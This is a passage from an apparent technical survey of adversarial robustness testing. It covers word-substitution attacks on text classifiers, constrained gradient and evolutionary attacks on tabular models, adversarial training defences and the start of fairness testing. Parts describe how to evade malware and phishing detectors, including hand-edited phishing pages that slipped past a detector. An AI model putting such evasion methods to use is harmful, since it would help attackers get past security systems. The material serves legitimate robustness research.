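In a news story about Turkey and the European Union, GBDA changed "European Commission" to "eurozone Union" with the fluency loss and to "Thecom Commission" without it. But a fluent edit can still change the correct label. One published success comes from a task where the model decides whether one sentence contradicts another. The first sentence says that pesticide levels should not exceed official limits where these are available, and the second says that there is "no assigned value" for the maximum.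 GBDA replaced "no" with "varying", and the model stopped predicting a contradiction. The model may well have been right, because the word "no" had made the sentences conflict.

GBDA can only replace tokens, the words or word fragments that a model reads; it can't insert or delete them. Turning tokens back into text can also change the model's input. The tokens "jui" and "cy" spell "juicy", but the model may split that word into "juic" and "y" when it reads the text again. Guo and colleagues found such mismatches in about 2% of tokens and measured all their accuracies on the re-tokenized text.

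### CGDTest: changing only the names

CGDTest handles text by restricting where a change may occur. Nagisetty and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Find the named entities in the text, such as people and places, with a standard language-processing library.
2. Use an encoder to turn the text into a list of numbers of fixed length, padding short texts at the end. The position of each word in the list shows which numbers belong to names.
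3. Add a condition that every number outside those regions must keep its original value.
4. Run CGD until the classifier gives a wrong label.
5. Use a decoder to turn the numbers back into text.
6. Discard the result if the words outside the names are no longer similar to the original.

The constraint loss for the third item is the sum of the absolute changes outside the names. A mask would be simpler here.

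Nagisetty and colleagues tested CGDTest on 100 tweets and a classifier that detects offensive language. The classifier used the last layers of BERT and had about 100,000 parameters. They compared CGDTest with five attacks from TextAttack, a Python framework that lets testers combine various search methods and constraints. The particle swarm attack keeps a population of altered texts and moves them towards the most successful ones. The Pruthi attack, like DeepWordBug, changes characters.

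| Tool | Attack success rate | PAR2 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| CGDTest | 73% | 32,604 |
| Particle swarm | 74% | 33,344 |
| HotFlip | 67% | 41,440 |
| Pruthi | 64% | 44,495 |
| TextFooler | 59% | 51,617 |
| DeepWordBug | 56% | 55,222 |

CGDTest and the particle swarm had nearly the same success rate. With only 100 tweets, even the six-point gap to HotFlip could be chance. PAR2 mostly reflects failures. If the time limit was 600 seconds, as in the image experiment, each of CGDTest's 27 failures counts as 1,200 seconds, and together they make up 32,400 of its 32,604 seconds. That leaves about 2.8 seconds per success, compared with 29 for the particle swarm. On that assumption, CGDTest was about ten times faster when it succeeded, even though the two PAR2 scores differ by only 2%.

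The attacks also followed different rules. CGDTest could change only names, while the others could change other words or characters under their own conditions. The success rates therefore don't show which search would do best under the same rules.

### Whether a new name keeps the label

Nagisetty and colleagues argue that changing a name often leaves grammar and meaning intact, citing one study of argument classification. This is plausible for some tasks. For example, a tweet that insults one politician is usually just as offensive if it insults another. But "Never trust Comcast" is a complaint about a company, while "Never trust Catholics" attacks a religious group, so a classifier can correctly label only the second as offensive. News topics depend on names even more, since replacing a country with a company can turn world news into business news.

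The method also restricts where the text changes but not which word replaces the name. The decoder could replace it with an ordinary noun or a negative word. A tester could require the new word to be a name of the same type, but the published formula contains no such condition.

### What an exact decoder costs

The search needs a decoder that exactly reverses the encoder. Otherwise a tweet could come back with different words even if the attack changed nothing. Nagisetty and colleagues acknowledge that their decoder isn't always exact, so they discard some results. Each discarded result wastes a search, and the tool may miss a real weakness in how the classifier handles that tweet.

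Even a decoder that recovers the original text exactly can produce tweets that don't fool the classifier. Suppose CGD finds a list of numbers z that the classifier mislabels, and the decoder turns z into a tweet. When the classifier receives that tweet, the encoder produces a new list, which may differ from z and lead to the correct label. Rounding to the nearest word causes the same problem. The remedy is to encode the finished tweet again and check its label, as GBDA does with re-read tokens. Nagisetty and colleagues don't mention this check, so it is unclear whether their 73% counts lists of numbers or finished tweets.

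A search for paraphrases doesn't need exact recovery, because it only has to keep the meaning. *SPARTA* (2025) searches the internal space of a text autoencoder, a paired encoder and decoder. It doesn't use the gradients of its target, a model that marks the part of an image matching a written request. For comparison, *SPARTA* also runs GBDA with full access to the target. It replaces GBDA's classification loss with one that measures errors in the marked region, but keeps the fluency and similarity losses, which were evidently easy to carry over from text classifiers to a new kind of model.

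### Stricter checks on meaning and grammar

Morris and colleagues examined whether attacks met their intended constraints. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether a change preserved a text's meaning, and proposed 4 ("agree") as the minimum. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and a genetic algorithm 2.70. LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker, found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic algorithm's had more errors than the originals. Many of these errors were ones that people rarely make, such as "we wanting".

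They then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its conditions. The minimum cosine similarity between swapped words rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the similarity between whole texts had to reach 0.98, and LanguageTool had to find no new errors. Human ratings of how well the meaning was preserved rose to about 4, but the attack success rate fell sharply. The last two rows below are for tasks in which the model judges how two sentences relate.

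| Data | TextFooler | Stricter conditions | Stricter, but no word-similarity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% |

The word-similarity check accounted for most of the drop in attack success. Removing only the grammar check never raised the success rate by more than two percentage points. The choice of search method also had little effect on success. On the short film reviews, the genetic algorithm succeeded 12.0% of the time under the strict conditions, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's greedy search, but needed more than 160 times as many queries to the model.

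Morris and colleagues conclude that the models were relatively robust to valid synonym swaps. This is a reasonable reading of the table, but the searches filtered swaps by automatic scores, and a swap that people would accept may still score below 0.98. The low success rates therefore apply to one kind of attack under one set of thresholds, and paraphrases could expose errors that these searches missed.

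### How people read the altered texts

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, had 378 people judge texts from nine word-based attacks on sentiment classifiers. The participants labelled each text as positive or negative and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. A selection of the results:

| Texts | Participants gave the original label | Participants suspected a computer |
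|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.78% | 21.43% |
| All nine attacks | 71.86% | 60.33% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |

Participants disagreed with the original label for 28.14% of the altered texts and 11.22% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement.

TextFooler preserved labels well here, although Morris and colleagues found that it often failed to preserve meaning. These findings are compatible because a film review's meaning can change while the review stays negative. BAE uses a language model to find words that fit a gap, and "bad" fits "a ___ film" as well as "good" does. Its texts were among the less suspicious, but participants recovered the original label only slightly more often than they would have by guessing. A fluency check alone therefore does little to ensure that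 the label is preserved.

Limiting the number of changed words did not reliably preserve a text's label either. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words changed and whether people kept the original label, though people did find texts with more changes more suspicious and less clear.

If people also confirmed the label for only 63.5% of the tweets altered by the particle swarm, CGDTest's closest competitor, about 47 of the swarm's 74 successes would remain. A one-point difference in success therefore means little until people have checked the altered texts. The calculation doesn't put CGDTest ahead, because reviews and tweets may differ and nobody in this study judged CGDTest's output.

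Automatic checks can't yet replace those readers. LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while participants reported new errors in 40.6%. Xu and colleagues tried a version of BERT trained to recognise acceptable sentences, and it rated word salad as very acceptable.

People also find the task hard. For *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), researchers asked volunteers and paid workers to fool a classifier by rewriting film reviews under strict rules. Other people then compared the results with those of four automatic attacks. Under similar constraints, the machine-made texts were about as natural and grammatical as the human ones, so some of the awkwardness comes from swapping single words, whether a person or a program chooses them.

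## Tabular data: types, fixed features and relations

Tables pose the same problem as text wherever a feature holds a category, a count or a yes/no answer, because a small gradient step lands between allowed values. They also contain fixed features and relations between columns. In a 2025 systematic review, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues found that 13 of 19 gradient attacks on tables nevertheless adapt methods built for images. These adaptations differ mainly in how they alter the gradient step afterwards, which determines how far they can guarantee a valid record.

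### Features that can only be switched on

Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, adapted FGSM to malware detection. They describe each Windows program by 22,761 yes/no features, one for each system function the program may call. Removing a call could break the malware, so the attack may turn a 0 into a 1 but never a 1 into a 0. A program with the features (1, 0, 0) therefore has four permitted versions: itself, (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). The attack works as follows:

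1. Start from the program's features x.
2. Take 50 sign steps of 0.02 each, clipping every feature to the range from 0 to 1.
3. Round every feature to 1 if it is above a threshold, and to 0 otherwise.
4. Switch back on every feature that was on in x.
5. Keep the result if its loss is higher than the loss at x. Otherwise keep x.

Rounding at a threshold of 0.5 would undo any single step smaller than 0.5. Fifty steps of 0.02 add up to 1, so a feature can move from 0 to 1 if its gradient entry stays positive.

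The dFGSM method uses one fixed threshold, while rFGSM draws a random threshold for each feature, so that a value of 0.7 becomes 1 with a probability of 70%, as *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) explains. For example, if the sign steps take (1, 0, 0) to (0.4, 0.7, 0.3), a fixed threshold of 0.5 gives (0, 1, 0), and switching the first feature back on gives (1, 1, 0). Random thresholds produce (1, 1, 0) 49% of the time and one of the other three permitted inputs otherwise.

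Al-Dujaili and colleagues also tried two methods that keep every feature at a legal value. At each step, bit gradient ascent switches on every feature whose slope is at least the root-mean-square of all the slopes. Bit coordinate ascent changes only the feature with the steepest slope at each step. Both methods keep the highest-loss version they visit.

An ordinarily trained network missed 8.1% of unaltered malware, 99.7% after dFGSM, rFGSM or bit gradient ascent, and 41.7% after bit coordinate ascent. Part of the difference between the methods comes from how many features they can add. Bit coordinate ascent can add at most 50 in 50 steps, while the others have no limit, so the 99.7% doesn't measure how small a change is enough to evade detection.

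Line 4 of the procedure keeps every original call, but a working program with the new features may not exist, because the attack changes a list of features and not the program's file.

### Penalties for broken relations

"Never switch a feature off" applies to each feature separately, so a rule can enforce it exactly after the step. A relation between features needs a different treatment. C-PGD, which Simonetto and colleagues developed for the loan and network data discussed earlier, subtracts a penalty for broken relations from the loss and climbs the difference:

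xₜ₊₁ = Π(R(xₜ + α · sign(∇loss − Σ∇penalty))).

R is a repair and Π is the projection onto the budget. Fixed features have no entry in the gradient, so they never change.

The penalties follow nearly the same rules as CGDTest's constraint loss, except that "or" takes the smaller of two penalties instead of their product. For the loan record with seven open accounts, five total accounts and a term of 40 months, the penalty is 2 + min(4, 20) = 6, compared with a CGDTest loss of 82. The slope for the term is 1 instead of 16, so the term no longer outweighs the account counts.

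C-PGD includes a penalty in the gradient only if the penalty is convex. The repair handles the remaining conditions by rewriting the affected features after each step. But the projection comes last and can make a repaired feature violate its condition again, so neither the penalty nor the repair guarantees a valid record, and the tester has to check each result.

Simonetto and colleagues compared C-PGD with plain PGD, with PGD followed by a mathematical solver, and with their own evolutionary search, MoEvA2. The LCLD dataset contains Lending Club loans and has 10 relations between features. The CTU-13 dataset contains network traffic, some of it from botnets, and has 360 such relations. "Valid" in the table means the attack found a record that satisfies the constraints and lies within the budget.

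| Data | Attack | Valid | Misclassified | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | PGD | 0% | 22.2% | 0% |
| LCLD | PGD, then solver | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LCLD | C-PGD | 61.7% | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| LCLD | MoEvA2 | 100% | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| CTU-13 | PGD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CTU-13 | PGD, then solver | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CTU-13 | C-PGD | 0% | 17.6% | 0% |
| CTU-13 | MoEvA2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The penalty helped on the loan data but not on the network data. Simonetto and colleagues attribute the failure to the number of conditions, since 360 penalties can push a record's values in conflicting directions. DL2 had a similar problem with long lists of conditions.

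MoEvA2 doesn't use gradients. It starts with many copies of the original valid record, then mixes their features and alters some at random. It scores each new record on the model's confidence in the correct class, the distance from the original and the total penalty for violating constraints. The best records go on to the next round. MoEvA2 keeps the three scores separate, so an improvement in one doesn't have to outweigh a loss in another.

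On CTU-13, plain PGD fooled the network on every record but produced no valid inputs, while MoEvA2 found a valid counterexample for every record. A tester who dismissed PGD's results as unrealistic and relied on C-PGD would have wrongly concluded that the network was perfectly robust.

### Adaptive steps, repair and a second search

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, suspected that C-PGD had failed because of how it searched and not because it used gradients. C-PGD shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule, whether or not the search is making progress. Their replacement, CAPGD, makes four changes:

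- The first step is twice the budget. At set checkpoints, CAPGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the objective, or if the best value hasn't improved since the last checkpoint at the same step size. AutoAttack's version of PGD uses the same scheme.
- Each move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move, which carries the search through small bumps.
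- The attack runs once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget, in case the original lies next to a region of invalid records.
- After each step, a repair handles every relation of the form "feature = expression" by computing the right-hand side and writing the result into the feature.

The repair handles equations such as the instalment formula, which a penalty alone rarely satisfies exactly. Only the penalty handles inequalities such as "open accounts ≤ total accounts". Repairing one feature can also break another relation or exceed the budget. CAPGD's guarantee therefore comes from a final check, which counts a record as a success only if it is valid, misclassified and within the budget.

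Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first and then MoEvA2 on the records that CAPGD failed to turn into counterexamples. The researchers tested it on five neural networks designed for tables. They added two datasets to LCLD and the botnet data (CTU): URL, web addresses among which the model must find phishing links, and WIDS, intensive-care records. They attacked only records from the class that matters most in each dataset: loans that weren't repaid, botnet traffic, phishing links and patients who died. Each attack could move a record by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5. The table gives a selection of the robust accuracies and counts invalid results as failed attacks. LowProFool, a gradient attack that ignores relations between features, is the unconstrained baseline.

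| Data | Network | No attack | LowProFool | C-PGD | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | TabTransformer | 93.6% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 8.9% |
| LCLD | RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| LCLD | STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| WIDS | TabNet | 79.7% | 79.7% | 76.0% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% |
| CTU | TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
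| CTU | STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

LowProFool did not lower accuracy by more than 0.3 percentage points on any dataset or network. CAPGD did far better. It succeeded on every record where C-PGD or LowProFool had succeeded, and on 6,597 others. The gradient was therefore more useful than C-PGD's results had suggested, at least for data with up to a few dozen relations. On the CTU data, which has 360 relations, CAPGD did no better than C-PGD.

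The gradient's main advantage is speed. On the RLN network for LCLD, CAPGD took 1 second and MoEvA2 took 50. CAA took 10 seconds because CAPGD left so few records for the slower search. On the TabNet network for CTU, CAPGD took 7 seconds but gave no benefit, and CAA took 182 seconds, compared with 157 for MoEvA2 alone.

Removing only the adaptive steps from CAPGD raised TabNet's robust accuracy on WIDS from 10.2% to 42.3%. Removing the repair instead made a difference only on LCLD, the one dataset with non-linear relations, where TabNet's robust accuracy rose from 6.3% to 30.4%.

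Some of the apparent robustness on the CTU data disappeared with a longer search. The RLN network had 94.0% accuracy under CAA, but doubling MoEvA2's rounds reduced this to below 40%, and ten times as many rounds reduced it to zero. TabTransformer and STG remained robust even under the longest search. Running CAPGD for more iterations made no difference.

A larger budget sometimes made the attack less effective. For STG on LCLD, robust accuracy under CAA fell from 53.6% to 38.5% when the budget doubled from 0.5 to 1, then rose to 48.9% at a budget of 5. Every record within the smaller budget also lies within the larger one, so the true robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. Simonetto and colleagues note that conflicts between the value ranges and the relations can lead to invalid results when the budget is large. A tester who tried only the largest budget would have overestimated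 the network's robust accuracy by at least ten points.

### Learning the rules and solving for them

All of these attacks need a person to write down the relations. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) instead mines them from the data. It then searches for a misclassified record with legal types and uses a solver to change that record so that it obeys the relations.

The rules are denial constraints, a standard tool for finding errors in databases. Each one lists comparisons between two rows that can't all be true at once. In the loan data, a rule might forbid a pair of loans in which the first is larger, the rate and term are the same, and the first instalment is no higher than the second. To test a new record, CaFA compares it with a real row from the training data. If that row is the $10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months, the rule requires any larger loan on the same terms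 to have an instalment above $332.14. A true rule can still accept an impossible record, such as a $10,100 loan with an instalment of $333, when the correct instalment is $335.46.

The mining program, FastADC, accepts rules that up to 1% of the training data violates, so that a few faulty rows don't eliminate a useful rule. CaFA ranks the resulting rules, favouring short ones with broad support in the data, and keeps the best. Ben-Tov and colleagues checked the rules on a bank's customer records. They measured how many real records each set of rules accepted, and how many records it caught after they had deliberately broken one of four known relations. Sheatsley and colleagues had used Valiant's algorithm to learn rules.

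| Source of the rules | Number of rules | Real records accepted | Broken records caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

Ben-Tov and colleagues chose the set of 5,000 as the best compromise. It still rejects about one in eight real customers and misses a quarter of the broken records.

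The search stage, TabPGD, adapts PGD to the type of each feature:

1. Start from a random record near the original, with legal types.
2. Compute the input gradient, and take a sign step whose size for each feature is proportional to that feature's range.
3. Round whole-number features.
4. For each categorical feature, add the new gradient to the total from earlier steps and choose the category with the largest total.
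5. Clip each numerical feature to its legal range and to the budget, which is one thirtieth of its range.
6. Stop if the model's answer is wrong. Otherwise return to line 2.

Scaling by range lets a feature that runs from 0 to 60 move by 2 and one that runs from 0 to 30,000 move by 1,000. Rounding after each small step would never change a category, so line 4 keeps a running total, which lets evidence for a change build up over many steps. An optional extension repeats the whole search, each time freezing the feature that contributed least, until the attack changes as few features as possible.

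In the last stage, CaFA passes the record and the rules to a solver called Z3. It holds most of the features fixed and uses Z3 to find new values for the rest, releasing first the features that appear in the fewest rules. A binary search finds the smallest number of features that it has to release. Any answer from Z3 satisfies every rule in the list, which a penalty doesn't guarantee. But CaFA releases at most half the features, so Z3 may find no answer. If it does find one, the record may no longer be misclassified, because the rules don't require that.

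Both limits appear in the results. The table covers an ordinary network with five hidden layers on three datasets: phishing pages, the bank's customers and a census dataset called Adult.

| Attack | Phishing, misclassified | Phishing, valid | Phishing, both | Bank, both | Adult, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| PGD, then solver | 95.8% | 6.5% | 2.3% | 14.1% | 8.5% |
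| C-PGD | 99.4% | 3.7% | 3.4% | 10.9% | 25.4% |
| MoEvA2 | 57.0% | 80.2% | 43.5% | 8.8% | 20.5% |
| TabPGD | 99.8% | 19.4% | 19.3% | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| TabPGD, then solver | 78.5% | 88.5% | 67.0% | 28.4% | 32.5% |

On the phishing data, the solver raised the share of valid records from 19.4% to 88.5%, but it also restored the correct label for about a fifth of them. It did little for plain PGD, so projection works much better when the search has already respected the feature types and stayed close to the original record. The comparison exaggerates PGD's weakness, because Ben-Tov and colleagues gave PGD and C-PGD a budget of 100 per feature, which is effectively no limit. They chose the settings that gave each attack the most valid successes. CaFA ran about as fast as PGD and faster than the other methods that account for relations, and the solver was its slowest part.

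All these figures measure validity against the mined rules, so they depend on how good the rules are. On the bank data, CaFA succeeded about 78% of the time under a weak set of rules and about 30% under a strong one. Sheatsley and colleagues concluded from experiments that constraints make models considerably harder to attack, with success rates of at most 60% on phishing pages. With the same type of rules, CaFA reached 87.6%, and all its records complied. Those rules come from Valiant's algorithm, which caught only 7.9% of the broken bank records, so complying with them is weak evidence that a record is valid.

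To test whether the records could exist, Ben-Tov and colleagues took 11 phishing sites from the web, ran the attacks on their features and edited the pages by hand to match. To match CaFA's record for one site, they made the web address one character longer with one digit fewer, and added a "mailto" function in a part of the script that never runs. The page looked and worked as before, but the detector no longer flagged it. About 55% of the sites evaded the detector. CaFA with the mined rules did no better than a version that left them out and just changed as few features as possible. The rules missed subtle relations, such as those between different proportions of links, which the solver's changes sometimes broke.

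CaFA's mining stage also limits where a tester can use it. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) reports that CaFA isn't applicable to LCLD, URL and WIDS because there are too many constraints. There is therefore no direct comparison between CaFA and CAA on those datasets.

### Rising penalties and diffusion models

Nishad and colleagues adjust penalty weights as their method runs instead of fixing them in advance. The method minimises the size of the change to a record while adjusting a second set of variables, the multipliers, to maximise the cost of every condition the record still violates. One of these conditions is that the model must misclassify the record. A violation of size v has the cost λv + ½ρv², where λ is the multiplier and ρ is a weight. After every step, λ rises by ρv. For example, if a record has two more open accounts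 than total accounts, ρ is 1 and λ starts at 0, the push towards a valid record is 2 at first, then 4, then 6, and it keeps rising by 2 per step while the violation stays the same size. At regular intervals, the method also increases ρ for conditions that are still violated.

This would free the CGD search that stopped at 1.17, where two gradients cancelled, because the constraint's gradient would keep growing. It still gives no guarantee for a neural network, where the search may settle in a poor local solution. The reported success rates count only records that meet the conditions.

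One version of the method, CAPx, finds a separate change for each record, and the other, CAPX, finds a single change that works on many records. The table gives the success rate of CAPx on loan data and on two kinds of industrial and network data, with 300 iterations for every attack and an ℓ2 budget of 0.4.

| Data | PGD | MoEvA2 | CAPx |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD (loans) | 0.0% | 19.4% | 45.2% |
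| IDS (network intrusions) | 2.2% | 63.4% | 83.8% |
| WADI (water distribution) | 1.0% | 3.8% | 25.6% |

On the intrusion data, an iteration took 2.7 milliseconds for PGD, 7.0 for CAPx and 120.2 for MoEvA2. When MoEvA2's evolutionary search was given more resources (625 iterations and ten times as many candidate records), it overtook CAPx on LCLD, at 69.4% to 56.6%, though each iteration then took about six times as long as one of CAPx's.

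A single change that worked for all loans was much harder to find. CAPX succeeded on 2.9% of new LCLD records, while two earlier methods succeeded on none. Such low rates are plausible for data with tight non-linear relations, since adding $100 to every loan requires a different correction to each instalment. On traffic from medical devices, CAPX had a 75.4% success rate and took under four seconds, while the best earlier method had a 35.1% success rate and took about seven minutes.

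*Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model trained on the data as the projection. The method, CARDIFF, alternates between a few PGD steps and a refinement, in which the diffusion model pulls the record towards realistic ones in several small steps. After each small step, CARDIFF also takes a gradient step to reduce the total constraint violation. Because this requires a gradient, CARDIFF can't handle constraints with jumps unless they are smoothed first.

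| Attack on LCLD | Robust accuracy | Average violation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| C-PGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

CARDIFF came closest to satisfying the relations, but its average violation was still 1.8, and a lender's system could reject a record that is slightly wrong. The accuracies aren't comparable with those in CAA's tests because invalid records don't seem to have counted as failed attacks here. If they had, plain PGD couldn't have brought accuracy down to 46.6%, given that it produced no valid LCLD records in two other studies. CAPGD's large violation is surprising because the attack repairs equations at every step, but the measure adds up squared violations, so a few large ones may account for most of the total.

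### Tabular foundation models

TabularBench, a 2024 benchmark by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, collects datasets with written constraints, including LCLD, URL, WIDS and CTU, so that researchers can test models with CAA under the same conditions. According to Djilani and colleagues' summary of its results, every deep network for tables was vulnerable.

In June 2025, Djilani and colleagues applied the same attack to tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on artificial tables. An engineer gives the model a set of labelled rows, called the context, along with a new row, which the model classifies without further training. The model's answer depends on both the context and the new row, and an attacker can alter the new row.

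On LCLD, CAA reduced the robust accuracy of TabPFNv2 to 8.5% and that of TabICL to 10.2%, while STG, the most robust specialised network, kept 52.6%. The foundation models are still about as vulnerable as most of the specialised networks they might replace. In the 2024 tests with the same budget, the four specialised networks other than STG ended between 0.0% and 7.9% on LCLD.

Neural networks are also convenient substitutes when an attacker can't get the target model's gradients. An attacker can train one with only a small set of labelled rows. Djilani and colleagues found that adversarial records made using these substitutes often fooled random forests and XGBoost, two widely used methods based on decision trees, but worked less well against other neural networks.

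The defence gradually replaced rows in the context with attacked versions that kept their correct labels, without changing the model's weights. This raised robust accuracy on LCLD from 9.9% to up to 41.2% and worked better than retraining the weights. An STG network with ordinary adversarial training reached 81.5%.

The 81.5% accuracy under attack suggests that the adversarially trained STG network predicts default more often in general, because STG without adversarial training correctly classified only 66.4% of unpaid loans even before an attack. These tests attack only records from the critical class, so a model that predicted default for every loan would score 100%. Robust accuracy on this class is therefore informative only alongside the false alarm rate on the other class.

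### Training on valid and invalid records

Training on valid records doesn't protect a model against every attack that produces valid records. Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained malware detectors on each of their attacks, then tested every detector against all the attacks. The table shows how much malware each detector missed. The last column shows the results for an earlier attack by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, which directly raises the score for "harmless".

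| Training malware | Unaltered | dFGSM | rFGSM | Bit coordinate ascent | Grosse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 8.1% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 41.7% | 99.7% |
| dFGSM | 6.4% | 6.4% | 21.1% | 27.4% | 99.2% |
| rFGSM | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 35.0% |
| Bit coordinate ascent | 7.6% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 7.9% | 98.6% |

Every set of training examples followed the same rule, that features may only be added, but the protection they gave ranged from almost none to a great deal. The variety of the examples seems to explain much of this difference. Over the whole of training, rFGSM's random thresholds exposed the detector to about four times as many distinct malware records as ordinary training did, while bit coordinate ascent added almost none. The rFGSM detector was better protected, but its false alarms rose from 8.2% to 11.8% of harmless programs.

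Training on invalid records protected Dyrmishi and colleagues' botnet detector but hardly helped their malware detector. In the CAA study, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy trained their five networks on examples from plain PGD, which ignores relations between features, and then attacked them with CAA.

| Data | Network | No attack, before | No attack, after | CAA, before | CAA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
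| URL | TabTransformer | 93.6% | 93.9% | 8.9% | 56.7% |
| LCLD | RLN | 68.3% | 69.5% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| LCLD | VIME | 67.0% | 65.5% | 2.4% | 10.4% |
| LCLD | TabNet | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CTU | VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 94.0% |
| WIDS | VIME | 72.3% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 52.1% |

Unconstrained training can protect against valid attacks, as it did for RLN on the loans. But on the same loans it did little for VIME and left TabNet unable to recognise a single unpaid loan, so the type of data can't explain the difference. A lender would have to test its own network after training, with an attack that satisfies the constraints.

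Retraining on valid records also gave mixed results. Simonetto and colleagues tested the earlier LCLD network with an attack budget four times the one used in training. Retraining on C-PGD's records lowered MoEvA2's success rate only from 97.5% to 94.9%, while retraining on MoEvA2's own records lowered it to 85.2%. On the CTU-13 network, the same procedure cut MoEvA2's success rate from 100% to 0.8%. Results for random forests varied widely too. The success rate fell from 41.5% to 3.9% on loans, but only from 39.3% to 37.7% on malware. Because the networks, attacks and budgets differ, we can't tell from these figures whether valid or invalid records are better training material for loans. On LCLD, however, MoEvA2, the stronger attack, produced better training examples than C-PGD, although both supplied valid records.

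Simonetto and colleagues also tried to defend the model by adding relations. They chose pairs of important features and, for each pair, added an input feature that is 1 if exactly one of the two is at or above its average and 0 otherwise. If an applicant has an above-average income and asks for a below-average loan, the new feature is 1. An attack that raises the loan above the average must also change the new feature to 0, or the record is invalid.

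Adding the new features reduced C-PGD's success rate on LCLD to zero and MoEvA2's from 97.5% to 80.4%. On CTU-13, MoEvA2's success rate fell from 100% to zero without adversarial training. Combining the new features with retraining lowered MoEvA2's success rate on LCLD to 77.4%.

However, the extra relations don't restrict a real applicant. The lender calculates the new features from the others, so they are correct for any submitted application. The relations change the model and the search instead. The new features jump from 0 to 1 without a slope, which stops a gradient attack much as gradient masking does. Each jump also uses a full unit of the distance budget, although the applicant has done nothing extra. An attack that searched over the original features, recalculated the new ones and measured distance only on the originals would test this defence more fairly.

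## Fairness tests: changing only a protected attribute

The attacks on tabular models in the previous section look for a wrong decision, while a fairness test looks for two people who are alike in everything that should matter but get different decisions. The test doesn't need a correct label, because if two people deserve the same decision and get different ones, the model is wrong about at least one of them.

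### Similar people, same decision

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave this idea, individual fairness, a precise form. Their classifier M assigns each person a probability for every possible outcome, and it must satisfy

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every two people x and y.

The distance d measures how much the two people differ for the task at hand, and D measures how much their outcome probabilities differ. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and the first has a 70% chance of approval, the second must have a chance between 60% and 80%.

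Most neural classifiers are deterministic, so D is 0 if two people get the same decision and 1 if they don't. Any two people less than 1 apart under d must therefore get the same decision. This is a robustness property with d in place of the max norm. Nagisetty and colleagues write the conditions for an unfair pair and for an adversarial example in the same form, and only the distance differs.

Defining the distance is the hard part. Dwork and colleagues want the definition to be public and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. Most testers avoid the question by treating two records as alike if they differ only in protected attributes, such as gender, race or age. In effect, the perturbation budget is unlimited for protected attributes and zero for everything else.

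A model can also pass a fairness test by giving every input the same output, such as a refusal, so a pass means little unless the model's accuracy is also reported. In *Dissecting Global Search*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2025) tried six search methods on networks retrained to be fairer. None of the methods found an unfair pair in two of these networks, because both gave the same output for every input.

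### How ADF searches

If gender is the only protected attribute and has two recorded values, a tester can check a single record by running the model twice. Finding a record for which gender changes the model's output is much harder because there are so many possible records. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) counts 4.13 × 10¹⁵ for one dataset with 19 features.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling*, introduced the Adversarial Discrimination Finder (ADF), which uses input gradients for this search. An extended version, *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021), describes a global phase and a local phase. The global phase works as follows:

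1. Group the training records into clusters, so that the starting points are varied, and pick a record x.
2. Try every other combination of protected values. If the decision changes, save the record and stop.
3. Otherwise, choose as partner x′ the version whose output differs most from the output for x.
4. Compute the input gradient of the loss at x and at x′.
5. Where the two gradients have the same sign, move that feature one unit in the direction of the sign, in both records. Leave the protected attributes and all other features alone.
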